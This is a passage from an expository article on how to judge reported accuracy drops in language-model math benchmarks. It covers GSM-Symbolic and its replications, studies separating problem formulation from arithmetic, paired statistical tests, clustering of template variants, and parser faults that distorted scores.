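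Models also seem to use different parts to calculate an expression than to rewrite it. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for the internal connections that matter most for different tasks in five small models. The connections for calculating 2 × 1 + 3 overlapped with those for the same calculation in words, but much less with those for spelling out the expression without calculating it. Word problems fell in between, but that result is less reliable because the models solved only 11% to 37% of them.

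### Whether writing an expression is a fair test of formulation

The answer formats give formulation an advantage. A model writes 12 × (50/60) one symbol at a time and can use what it has already written, but it has to produce the number 10 all at once. Writing an expression is therefore already a way of working through the problem, which may be one reason additional reasoning helped so little.

A correct expression can also come from matching phrases. A model that has often seen "an hour" and "minutes" together may divide by 60 in the problem about Weng's earnings because of those words alone. The SVAMP problem about cookies tests this better, because the word "left" suggests subtraction but doesn't determine which quantities to subtract.

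Replacing numbers with letters changes the difficulty too. With written reasoning, Llama-3 8B answered at least 64.8% of the original GSM8K questions correctly but gave the right expression for only 56.7% when letters replaced the numbers. If a right answer requires setting up the problem correctly, the model must have set up more than 56.7% of the problems correctly, unless it recalled some of the answers. The choice of letters mattered less. When the models answered directly, using random letters instead of x, y and z lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 41.0% for Llama-3 8B and from 61.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5 7B.

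Grading errors can't explain the main result. GPT-4o mini graded the expressions written in letters, and in both of the mistakes that Cheng and colleagues print, it accepted an expression they had rejected. But the models also did better on the expressions with numbers, which GPT-4o mini didn't grade, than on calculation.

### Models that reason when told not to

These comparisons assume that a model told to answer directly does so. In November 2026, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues tested this assumption in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, and about 63% of these long replies contained a step towards the answer. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies to mathematics problems were long.

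To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, written reasoning added 16.0 points over these forced answers on competition problems. It seemed to add only 2.7 points over the answers the model gave when it was just instructed to answer directly. The model had answered 79% of the questions at length despite that instruction, so its score in the second comparison already included most of the benefit of written reasoning.

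Cheng and colleagues also relied on an instruction to stop their models from writing out their reasoning. If the models sometimes did so anyway, the benefit of written reasoning was larger than measured. This is a particular concern for the expressions, where the measured benefit was small and written reasoning is harder to detect from a reply's length, because the correct answer may itself be long.

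Unrequested reasoning would have to be very common to explain the whole pattern, though. If it helps as much as requested reasoning, a model that reasons in half of its "direct" replies will show half the true benefit. To shrink a true benefit of 58.7 points to 6.7, models would have to reason in 89% of those replies. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave long replies to 27% of GSM8K questions.

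Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can change how it answers, but it makes the comparison more stable. Without forcing, rewording the request for a direct answer changed which of two models seemed to benefit more from reasoning in 13% of GSM8K pairs. This fell to 1% when the researchers forced the answers.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Another way to separate the skills is to have the model write equations and a program calculate the result. Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve GSM8K problems by writing only equations. They trained separate versions to write the equations with numbers, descriptive names or letters. For each version, they scored both the model's own final answer and the result a program calculated from its equations.

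| Equations use | Example | Model's own answer | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 12/60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Descriptive names | hourly rate / minutes per hour = rate per minute | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| Letters | v0/v1 = v2, then v2 × v3 = v4 | 52.5% | 58.9% |

When the problems contained numbers, letting a program do the arithmetic made almost no difference. Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the models' main difficulty is writing the right equations. The model wrote down each intermediate result here, so it never had to do more than a step or so at once, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. Both findings can be true if arithmetic limits models that have to answer immediately and writing the equations limits models that can write out their steps.

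The results for letters again show that symbols make formulation harder. Even with a program doing the arithmetic, the version trained on letters scored about 9 points lower than the version trained on numbers. With descriptive names, the program's answers scored 6 points lower than the model's own. Either the model sometimes reached the right answer despite writing wrong equations, or the program couldn't interpret some of the equations, so the program's score is also an imperfect measure of formulation.

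The researchers also compare the 67.9% with the original model's published score of 84.5%, and estimate that leaving out the explanations lowered the score by 17 points. But ordinary training on GSM8K also lowered the model's score, to 77.0% in their own tests. Compared with that, the drop from leaving out the explanations was about 9 points.

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to reason in words with symbols in place of numbers. A larger model first replaces the numbers in the problem, and the trained model then works through it. A script extracts the equations, and an algebra program inserts the numbers and calculates the answer. Part of the training rewarded the model both for a correct result and for equations close to the reference solution.

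The researchers tested whether this helped when they changed the numbers in GSM8K problems, for example by adding digits or turning whole numbers into decimals or fractions. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and the strongest model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, original | Qwen2.5-0.5B, changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, original | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 42.4% | 34.8% | 91.8% | 84.1% |
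| Writing a program | 35.5% | 28.7% | 87.6% | 82.8% |
| AbstRaL | 46.7% | 46.7% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| AbstRaL, with the model doing every step itself | 46.1% | 46.0% | 88.9% | 88.6% |

Arithmetic alone does not explain the losses, because they persisted when a computer did the calculating. The models lost 6.8 and 4.8 points when they wrote programs, compared with 7.6 and 7.7 points when they reasoned in words. After AbstRaL training, the losses nearly vanished, even when the model did its own calculations. This suggests that the models' main difficulty with changed numbers was keeping to the right structure, although arithmetic may well have contributed for the stronger model.

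Written explanations were important for finding that structure. When Gao and colleagues trained two models to write the equations without explanations, accuracy on the original problems fell by about 18 points for both. Cheng and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from written reasoning, but they prompted existing models instead of training new ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

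### Arithmetic also involves choosing a method

Solvers often have a choice of methods for the calculation itself. The product 98 × 34 is easier to work out as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34, which gives 3,332. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 4,800 multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise when such a shortcut works. Each question comes in matched versions with a good shortcut, a partly useful one or none.

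With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, five models used shortcuts in 20% to 39% of their answers to four-digit questions that had a good shortcut. When the prompt told them to rely on intuition, estimation and easy calculations, the rate rose to between 68% and 86%. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. On eight-digit questions with a good shortcut, GPT-4.1-mini gained 15 points. Averaged over all lengths, Qwen3-8B gained nothing on questions with a good shortcut and lost 8 to 10 points on the others. It evidently used estimation where estimation fails, though the prompt had encouraged estimation.

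The models did worse at judging whether a shortcut was available. They correctly said "no" for 0% to 21% of the questions without one. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that models can carry out shortcuts but don't understand when those shortcuts work. However, the models had to say whether "mental math or a clever observation" would be much faster, and the answer is debatable for some of these questions. One of their examples without a shortcut is 47 × 40, which most people would solve by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence of misuse than the models' judgements are.

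A wrong calculation can come from choosing the wrong method as well as from a slip. A model that rounds when it needs an exact answer makes the same kind of mistake as one that uses the short newsvendor formula when the supplier refunds leftovers.

### Models that reason at length or run code

Cheng and colleagues tested small models from 2024. Current models usually write out their reasoning, and Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Poor mental arithmetic is therefore a much less likely explanation when such a model fails a school problem. It is even less likely when the model runs code, though the programs in Ran and colleagues' atmospheric science benchmark could do the arithmetic perfectly and still give answers that were wrong by a factor of two.

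In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the formulation of harder problems with the reasoning that follows it. They rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, as stories. In a harder version, they also hid some of the conditions in small sub-problems. For example, they might replace the number of indicator lights, 25, with the fact that the lights form exactly 300 pairs. GPT-5 solved 90.0% of the 2025 problems in their original form, 80.0% as stories and 66.7% with hidden conditions.

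They then had GPT-5 classify the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the stories, and about 80% were errors of formulation. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 failed to work out that a gear making at most six rotations per minute needs at least ten seconds per rotation. However, the researchers included only problems that the same model had solved in their original form. This excluded most problems whose mathematics was too hard for the model, so errors of formulation were bound to make up a large share of the remaining errors.

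In another test, models had to write down only the mathematical problem contained in each story. GPT-5 did this correctly 81.4% of the time, and when its formulation was right, it solved the problem 82.7% of the time. The remaining failures included faulty logic as well as arithmetic errors.

The separate test probably understates GPT-5's ability to formulate problems. When GPT-5 solved a problem, the grader, o1-mini, accepted its formulation only 85.6% of the time, although a correct solution should nearly always require a correct formulation. Some of these rejections may be grading errors, since o1-mini agreed with people on just over 90% of the answers they checked.

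Arithmetic is still a plausible explanation for a model's failures in a few situations. Some tests still require a one-word answer with no room to calculate, as Xu and colleagues' altered CLadder questions did. A model without access to code can make mistakes in calculations with many digits, and a model may reach its length limit before it finishes, as some did in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

Researchers who remove inputs from a question can distinguish setup errors from arithmetic errors by asking the model for both an expression and an answer, then having a program evaluate the expression. If a model writes 300 × 9/12 for the newsvendor problem but answers 220, it has miscalculated. If it writes 300 × 3/12 and answers 75, its arithmetic is right but its setup is wrong.

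## Reported drops that shrink when the data are checked

The best-known dispute over whether a reported drop in accuracy is real concerns GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Apple researchers released in October 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. Many readers took its results as proof that language models can't reason. Later checks found that some of the reported drops were too small to distinguish from chance and that others may have come from the way the questions were edited.

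### Two edits to school word problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, making 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

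Their second edit added a clause that was meant to be irrelevant. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Added clause |
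|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

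Like a stripping test, GSM-Symbolic compares scores on original and edited questions, but neither of its edits removes anything needed to solve them. In both kinds of test, scores can differ because there are too few questions, because the edit makes the questions harder or ambiguous, or because the grading is faulty.

### Whether new numbers lowered accuracy at all

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average over the 50 new sets differed from the original score. Their test treated the original score as exact, although it came from only 100 answers. Gemma2-9b-it's 87% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so it could easily have scored 83% or 91% on another 100 problems of the same kind. The same test also gave a p-value below 0.001 for o1-mini's rise of 1.5 points. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect, and values below 0.05 are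 usually called significant. Yet two more correct answers on the original problems would have turned o1-mini's rise into a fall.

They also found it striking that a model's score varied so much between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argues that chance alone would produce such variation. If a model is right 79.1% of the time, its scores on independent sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points, probably lower because every set used the same 100 templates.

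The ICLR Blogposts analysis then compared each model's two scores with a test that accounts for random variation in both. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better.

Two of those four results look like clerical errors. In the published table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average on the new problems, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have the same average on the new problems, 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. If someone copied one row's result into the other, Gemma-7b's 24-point drop and Llama3-8b's 14-point gain may not be real.

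A later rerun supports this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models. Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original problems and 47.7% on the new versions, while Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. Some other scores also differed from the published ones, by up to 22 points on the original problems. One reason may be that Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't said exactly which versions of the models they used.

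Długosz and colleagues analysed their results with a mixed model, which estimates the effect of the edit while allowing templates to differ in difficulty. They repeated the estimate 2,000 times on templates drawn at random with replacement, to see how much it depended on the choice of templates. The change was significant for eight of the 20 models. But 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average even if nothing has changed. After a correction for this, only the fall for Microsoft's small phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

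In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models still scored lower on the new problems, and the average fall was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point fall was not statistically significant, so 100 templates are evidently too few to detect a fall of that size reliably.

The 19 falls aren't independent evidence, though, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems and many of the models are versions of one another. If the new numbers happened to be slightly harder than the original ones, nearly every model would do worse on them. The ICLR Blogposts analysis tried to reduce the overlap by testing two sets of seven less closely related models, and the p-values were 0.047 and 0.078, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

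### Whether the new numbers were harder

The template made from Sophie's problem can't generate the original. The original total is 62 and the tube holds 14 balls, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500 and tubes of 85 to 200 balls. The template's larger numbers make arithmetic mistakes more likely.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated the size of this effect from how often two models made mistakes in plain addition. By this estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations in Sophie's problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference is only 0.8 points. Both estimates rest on one template, which may not be typical.

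Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. In a solution with four operations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9. So arithmetic errors may explain about a quarter of the drop, but probably not all of it.

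Długosz and colleagues checked the whole dataset and found that the new problems do contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. When they controlled for number size in the eight models with significant changes, the effect of the edit was no longer significant for four of them. This suggests that number size explains some of the effect, but an effect can lose significance without getting much smaller.

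Their evidence about phi-2 is stronger. When the model wrote a Python program and a computer did the arithmetic, its 20-point fall disappeared. It scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions with one program format, and 66.0% and 63.8% with another. The only fall that remained under the strictest test therefore seems to come mainly from arithmetic.

Arithmetic doesn't explain every case. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B lost 7.9 and 6.9 points with the original prompt, and large numbers had little effect on them. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for these two drops was patterns learned from training data. If so, the patterns had little to do with names. Mirzadeh and colleagues report results for six models, including Gemma2-9b-it and Mathstral, on versions with new names and the old numbers. Five scored 1 to 3 points higher than on the originals, and the sixth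 scored slightly lower.

### Whether the added clauses were irrelevant

The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that every model did worse by a statistically significant margin when a clause was added to the problems. The dispute is about whether the models' answers to these problems were wrong.

The literal answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but 185 could come from a sensible guess about what the examiner wanted. The sentence introduces the five small kiwis with "but", and people who write school problems rarely mention a number for no reason.

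In other examples, the model's answer is more clearly wrong. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers that "now cost" $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

In March 2026, a replication with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tested how much of the drop in accuracy came from ambiguous clauses. Apple hadn't released the problems with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the problems. On those, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was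 distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because the original study also tested it and found a drop of about 32 points. Its recovery on the filtered problems therefore can't be due to progress in AI since 2024. With only 117 problems, the replication could have missed a loss of a few points, but it is very unlikely to have missed a loss of 30.

The filter may have been too strict, however. It rejected a clause saying that the items were on sale for €12 each last month, though a careful reader asked about today's price would ignore it. A language model may call a clause ambiguous whenever the clause would mislead a language model, and in that case the filter removed fair but difficult problems along with unfair ones. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, passed 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed about individual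 clauses. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either judge, which makes the result more convincing. Asking people to solve the same problems would settle which clauses are ambiguous.

Ambiguity also can't explain one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' own results. They put eight solved examples in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored, which should have made it clear that such clauses didn't matter. But Llama3-8b-instruct's accuracy rose only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and Phi-3-medium's fell from 29.4% to 22.6%. These small models had real difficulty with irrelevant clauses, though this result doesn't show whether larger models did too.

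The original claim is therefore partly right. Many small models from 2024 probably did a few points worse on problems with new numbers, partly because the numbers were larger. Added clauses misled the models of that time far more, even when the text was clear, although nobody can tell how much of the reported drop reflects real mistakes without seeing the problems. The evidence doesn't support the hypothesis that language models in general can't reason logically, and the fact that clauses that passed the filter had only a small effect on GPT-4o counts against it.

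### Comparing each question with its edited version

Suppose a model answers 500 questions before and after an edit, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The two percentages leave out how many individual answers changed:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 410 | 40 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 35 |

The model lost 40 questions and gained 15. The other 445 tell us nothing about the direction of the effect, since their results didn't change. If the edit had no effect, each of the 55 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

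(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4.

A value this large has a p-value below 0.001. A test that ignores the pairing and just compares 90% with 85% gives a p-value of about 0.02. The 95% margin of error on the 5-point fall is 2.9 points with pairing and 4.1 without. The researcher would need about twice as many questions to get the same precision without pairing.

The same drop can be much weaker evidence. If the model had lost 70 questions and gained 45, its accuracy would still have dropped from 90% to 85%, but McNemar's test statistic would be 5.4, with a p-value of 0.02. We would expect roughly this pattern if success on a question did not predict success on its edited version. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless researchers publish the losses and gains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends testing the differences between paired answers instead of the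 difference between two averages.

Some of the changes will be ordinary variation between runs. The software library *evalci* (2026), which compares evaluations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing results by question and averaging over several answers to each question can reveal differences several times smaller.

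Selecting questions that the model has already solved can create a drop even if the edits have no effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question on any run, and the researcher keeps only the questions it solved on the first run. Its score on the originals is then 100% because of the selection, but it will score about 90% on the edited versions. Running the original questions again after the selection shows how much of the drop comes from the selection.

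### Why 50 variants don't count as 50 questions

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but variants of one template aren't. They share a story and a solution, so a model that misreads one will often misread the rest.

Suppose the 500 questions are ten variants each of 50 templates. The 40 losses might come from four templates, on which the model failed every variant after the edit, and the 15 gains from two others. The evidence is then closer to four losses against two gains, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 69% of the time. The p-value below 0.001 came from treating the ten variants of each template as independent questions.

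Real data usually fall between these extremes. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each problem nearly doubled it, to 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error.

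GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 new problems come from only 100 templates. If a model scored 80% by getting either all or none of each template's variants right, the standard error would be 4 points, compared with 0.6 for 5,000 independent problems. Adding variants also doesn't make the score on the original problems more precise, because each template has only one original.

Researchers can correct for this by treating the template as the unit of analysis. They can either resample whole templates, as Długosz and colleagues did, or average the results for each template before comparing them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. The same approach applies to stripping tests that delete several different inputs from one problem.

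### Empty and cut-off answers

A correct analysis can't make up for scores that don't reflect what the model answered. Such scores can result from faulty answer keys, like those for the atmospheric science questions, or from limits on response length.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their own earlier study of how seven models play games. In one game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent can challenge the claim. The researchers had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The parser, which extracts a move from the text, then silently entered a fixed move of claiming 1 and never bluffing.

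The parser supplied 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's, so the study had described the strategy of a model that had chosen few of its own moves. In an auction, the parser substituted the theoretically best bid, so Kimi K2 seemed to bid perfectly even though it gave no usable answer 89% of the time.

Another fault created a false difference between versions of a prompt. The first release reported that two models stopped bluffing altogether when the researchers described the same game in more formal or more minimal language. In fact, the logs for those versions lacked a field that the analysis needed, and the software recorded the missing values as zero. The corrected bluffing rates, for players with a low number, were:

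| Model | Original wording | Formal wording | Minimal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

The new wording had no visible effect on one model and made the other bluff far more, the opposite of the first report. These transcripts contained no empty answers, and reading a few of them would have revealed the bluffs.

A length limit can also affect one version of a question more than the other. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang and colleagues included a prompt that forbade shortcuts and required models to do every calculation digit by digit. The 512-token limit cut off 30% to 60% of the open-weight models' responses. On four-digit questions with a good shortcut, Qwen3-30B scored 68% with an ordinary prompt and 26%, about chance level, with the strict one.

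Zhuang and colleagues warn that the cut-offs lowered the scores, so those scores alone don't show that the model depends on shortcuts. If 60% of its responses to the strict prompt were cut off and marked wrong, it would have been right on 65% of those it finished, almost the same as before. The finished ones were probably easier, so this isn't a fair estimate of its ability either. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers don't list among the models with this problem, rose from 78% to 90.5% with the same strict prompt.

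Stripping tests are especially prone to this fault because reasoning models often write much more when an input is missing, as they did in Fan and colleagues' experiment. An output limit that is high enough for the intact questions could cut off many responses to the stripped ones. The score would then fall even if the model was about to give the right answer or say that there isn't one.

A prompt's format can affect accuracy even when the problems stay the same. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples in their prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21%, with many empty answers.

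### A checklist for reading a reported drop

- **Losses and gains.** Look for the number of questions the model lost and the number it gained. Two averages aren't enough.
- **Independent problems.** Count templates or source problems instead of variants, and check that the margin of error does too.
- **Number of comparisons.** If the study tested many models or edits, expect about one false alarm in every 20 tests at the 5% level.
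- **Choice of questions.** If the researchers kept only questions that the model had solved, look for a second run on the unedited versions.
- **Other effects of the edit.** Read some of the edited questions. Check whether the numbers got larger, the wording became odd or the right answer became debatable, and whether people solved the edited versions.
- **Unusable responses.** Look for the share of empty, cut-off and unreadable responses in each version, and for how the grader scored them.
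- **The expected score.** Work out what a competent solver would score on the edited questions, which may be above chance, and consider whether the model might have switched to another method.
- **The models and the data.** Check which versions of the models the researchers tested, and whether they published the questions and responses.
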